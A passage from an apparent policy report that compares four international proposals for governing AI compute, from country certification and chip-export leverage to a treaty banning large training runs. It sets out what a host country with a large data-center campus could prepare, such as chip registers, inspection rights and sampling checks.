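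The most restrictive proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban large training runs everywhere. Its unit for counting chips is the "H100-equivalent", the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

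| Step | Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Training limits (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | Data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips | Large data centers, plus a registry of advanced chips | Large providers of computing | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Inspectors | National regulators, audited by the international body | National regulators, later joined by the agency at the largest clusters | National regulators, checked by international experts and other members | Coalition inspectors, plus national intelligence services |
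| What they measure | Chips bought, training FLOP, security and customers' frontier work | Chip locations, training runs, security and test results | Dangerous capabilities and the largest users of cloud computing | Chip locations and use, training FLOP and training methods |
| Result of a breach | The country loses its certificate and faces trade bans | The country gets no more advanced chips | Expulsion, with loss of chips and AI software | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
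| Who can withhold chips or access | Certified countries | The United States and its chipmaking allies | The same countries | The coalition led by the United States and China |

### Certifying the country

Trager and colleagues use civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It can't ground planes itself, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of the UN agency's standards. An AI organization would likewise judge each country and leave the penalties to its members.

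Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. They might also have to write these bans into law to keep their own certificates. Governments often avoid punishing a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes another will bear the cost. If the bans were already law, the penalty would apply automatically, and a government would have to change the law to avoid imposing it.

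To earn a certificate, a host would need to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centers. The last two licenses resemble the tenant and operator licenses that a host could create for the campus. A data center would have to account for the chips it bought, protect models against theft, and report customers that train frontier models. It could not rent computing to an unlicensed developer.

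The specimen condition requires testing when a developer plans to release a model or use it widely inside the company, but Trager and colleagues want information before training starts. Belfield does too, and expects early notice to develop into a risk assessment of each planned run. A host could close this gap by requiring the developer to declare a training run a month in advance, along with its expected FLOP and the sites involved.

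A host with one campus and few specialists could ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf. The host would still impose any legal penalty, but it would not have to build a full inspection service first.

The import ban is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Airport officials can identify the airline operating a flight, but customs officers cannot tell from a machine part whether its manufacturer designed it with help from a model running at an uncertified campus. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, so the threat to withhold chips may be more credible than the threat to refuse products.

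### Withholding the next generation of chips

Belfield and O'Keefe rely on that threat. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that lost access to new chips would keep the ones it had but fall behind as others bought better ones.

The owner of the 300 MW campus would feel the effect when its chips were due for replacement, after about four years on the assumption used earlier. By then the owner would have a strong reason to press the host government to comply. The host's own condition gives nobody this kind of power over the host, which can stop enforcing it at any time.

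Belfield proposes that the agency expand inspections gradually, first checking whether companies had published what they promised, then trying remote monitoring, and only later visiting the largest data centers. He points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which started in 1957 with safeguards for research and small power reactors. Its model agreement on wider inspections came only in the early 1970s, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

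O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Under his plan, member governments write the agreed standards into their own laws. The body's experts and other members then check compliance, while powerful members also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. He warns that governments might be lenient with their own leading companies, and that nobody yet knows whether verification would work at an acceptable cost.

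Members would also receive benefits, which could include cheap access to models or reserved computing capacity. A host might find a share of the campus's computing capacity more attractive than the promise of a safer world. But a government could accept the chips and then leave the agreement, so O'Keefe wants benefits that a departing member cannot keep.

The chip agreement also has political drawbacks. Belfield expects complaints that it divides countries unfairly, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent losing access. China would have a further reason to object if an American-led group wrote the rules. But American export controls already restrict China's purchases, and the agreement would at least set out how a country could regain access.

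### An allied project that would train in America

Belfield's proposed partnership would change what host countries do. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly pay for very large clusters and train frontier models there. He expects the clusters to be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies would contribute money, energy, chips and researchers. The United States would consult them but make the main decisions.

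A campus abroad could then run the finished models for local customers under a license, with monitoring to prevent copying. Frontier training would move to the joint project as private companies joined it. A host that had hoped to use local training to get early access for its testers would need to negotiate that access as a partner.

The size of future training runs makes this a practical question as well as a legal one. In 2024 Belfield projected that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030 at a data center using 5 GW. Even with the faster chips assumed earlier, the 300 MW campus would need about 21 years to complete that run. It could contribute to the largest runs or train smaller models, but a host with one such campus would see only part of frontier work.

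Belfield considers the partnership safer and more legitimate than a purely private or national project, but the least feasible of the three. The United States might not want to share access or benefits. But its allies have some bargaining power, because they supply chipmaking equipment, electricity and researchers that an American project would need.

### A treaty that would ban frontier training

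Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide coalition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission, and companies could keep running existing models. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

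The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, one-hundredth of the specimen condition's threshold. At the slower chip speed, the 300 MW campus would reach that limit in less than five hours. A host could therefore let a developer train a model and test it thoroughly, and the training run could still break the treaty by a wide margin. To comply, the campus would have to switch almost entirely to inference and small, approved training runs.

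The limit on unmonitored chips is even lower. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could reach that level in just over two months.

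This is why the treaty would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. A host could not enforce these restrictions just by counting chips and FLOP. It would need legal power over research, including research by people who never visit the campus.

The researchers concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say governments currently lack the political will to adopt it. Their case depends on the danger being large enough to justify these drawbacks. A host that wants frontier development to be safer, and expects to earn money from it, may agree with them about inspections but not about the ban.

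### What a host could have ready

A register of AI chips would be useful under all four proposals. Besides serial numbers, the host could record each chip's type, owner, location and main tenant, and when it arrived or left. Belfield proposes a "chain of custody" in which the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. He thinks an international registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A host could compare those reports with what its inspectors found.

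A register limited to large grid connections would miss many of the sites these proposals cover. At 2 kW per chip, Trager and colleagues' 1,000-chip threshold corresponds to 2 MW, far below the 30 MW at which Australia's proposed standards start, and 16 chips would draw 32 kW. If importers had to register chips instead, the host could also find small sites, but it would still miss smuggled chips and chips that arrived before the rule.

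Recording chip types and numbers would also make it easier to change thresholds later, because a treaty body could apply a new threshold to the same data. If one host instead registers only sites above 30 MW and another only sites above 100 MW, the treaty body can't reconstruct the entries missing from the second register.

Inspection rights need to be arranged in advance because the operator may have promised its tenants privacy. The host's license could require every lease on the campus to let inspectors enter the halls, read serial numbers and check seals on selected equipment. Tenants would not have to reveal their code. Belfield suggests checking randomly chosen chips or racks, partly because fear of losing trade secrets can defeat an inspection system. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry cited that fear when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

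Random checks work well against large violations. If an operator removed 1 percent of the campus's 150,000 chips without reporting it to the register, inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But if only 17 H100s were missing, just enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored site, inspectors would have to look for about 24,000 chips for the same chance. A host's inspectors could therefore be well prepared for Belfield's agency but still need far more staff, or better chip tracking, under the treaty.

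The host's incident channel could become a national contact point. The institute would already receive a developer's 24-hour notice and know how to pass it to other governments without revealing secrets. Under a treaty, the same channel would have to handle a different kind of report, such as one about a missing batch of chips or an undeclared training run. Those reports might implicate a foreign government as well as a company, so the host would have to decide in advance who could send them.

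Trained inspectors may be the hardest of these to create quickly. An inspector who has checked a working campus will know how operators replace broken chips and move customers between halls, and which records are usually wrong. The host could send these inspectors to help other countries, much as Trager and colleagues want their international body to lend experts.

### The compute that hosts cannot reach

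More than four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, on the estimates given earlier, so even perfect registers in every other country would leave it out. A host can ask an American developer for records of its compute in Texas as part of an access agreement, but it can't send inspectors there without American consent. An agreement with an American company also gives the host no information about a Chinese company.

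The proposals treat China differently. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. O'Keefe leaves Chinese membership open. Scher and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential, since they estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between those two countries that others could ignore might last a couple of years.

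That estimate gives host states a reason to prepare even though their share of compute is small. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, developers and governments elsewhere would become the main way around them. A host with a chip register and working inspections could stop evasion on its territory sooner than one that first had to find the chips.

The official US–China dialogue on AI that began in autumn 2026 could help with coverage only if it led to checks on both countries' data centers, because talks alone give neither government a right to inspect the other's sites. Cold War arms control suggests that the first checks might be remote. As Belfield recounts, the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its soil, so agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence. Governments could use similar methods to at least count large data centers.

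A third country that hosted both American and Chinese operators might help the two governments try closer inspection. It could apply the same inspection procedure to both, and the two governments could then see whether the procedure protected commercial secrets. They might still refuse such inspection at home, and Washington would probably object if Chinese officials took part in visits to an American-run site.

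Calls from within the AI industry to pace development raise a related problem, because outsiders need something they can measure to check a promise to slow down. Suppose developers agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP during 2027. If one of them declared a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a third of the work done at the 300 MW campus, the host could check only that third.

A limit on training compute would also not cover progress from faster research, so an agreement on pacing would need evaluators working at developers as well as inspectors at data centers. Host conditions could provide some of the inspectors and, through the access agreement, copies of the evaluators' reports.

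Above all, a host condition can't make governments agree on what to limit. The agency Belfield proposes would promote frontier AI while trying to make it secure, whereas the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would stop its development for as long as necessary, perhaps decades. Both would need chip counts and inspectors, so a country can collect every serial number at the campus without deciding which aim it supports.

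### Do host conditions prepare for a treaty or make one harder?

Supporters can point out that international bodies usually depend on national ones. The aviation agency audits countries that already have regulators, and nuclear inspections became stricter over decades. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with transparency and confidence-building before moving to a full ban. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the regime and use trade policy to attract others.

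But in aviation and nuclear energy, countries also had something to lose if they stayed out. An airline could lose access to foreign airports, and a government could lose access to nuclear material and equipment. Countries that don't adopt host conditions face no comparable penalty. Host states could build excellent registers, but the chipmaking countries might never attach consequences to those registers.

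Hosting may weaken a government's support for strict limits. A country that has spent years attracting frontier training will have companies, workers and tax revenue that depend on it. Its finance ministry might oppose a treaty even if its inspectors were ready for one. This risk comes mainly from the campus and would exist without any safety condition, but it means that more experience with inspections may not lead a government to support a ban.

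The opposing argument is that host conditions make rules differ between countries and drive compute away. Trager and colleagues warn that country-by-country regulation can leave some places poorly regulated and make rules inconsistent elsewhere. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as tax havens attract money.

That danger is greatest when the condition is expensive for the developer, such as one that delays a worldwide release. Any agreement that includes the United States can still cover a project that moves there, but if the project moves to a country that rejects international inspection, its chips become harder to find later.

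A future chip agreement could stop new deliveries to a compute haven but could not remove the chips already there, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. If an operator moved its machines abroad, the last entry in the host's register would help by showing what left and who took responsibility for it. The register would not help with a campus that the operator had built elsewhere from the start.

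The evidence favors starting with registers, inspection rights and incident reports, because nearly every proposal could use them and they give companies little reason to leave. The evidence for national limits on training is weaker. A host that sets its own limit may push training elsewhere, and a later treaty might set a limit a hundred times lower.

A host can allow for that uncertainty in the campus's license. The following wording is illustrative:

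"If this country joins an international agreement on AI computing, the institute may share the site register with the body that administers the agreement and admit that body's inspectors. The institute may also replace the limits in this license with those in the agreement after 12 months' notice."

The notice period would give the developer time to finish or move its work. But a company deciding whether to spend $30 billion would also want to know how much of its business might remain after a change. The host could promise that the campus may keep running models it already serves, unless the agreement itself forbids this. A campus used mostly for inference would then lose little under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. An owner that had built its campus for frontier training would want a lower price, a longer notice period or a different country.
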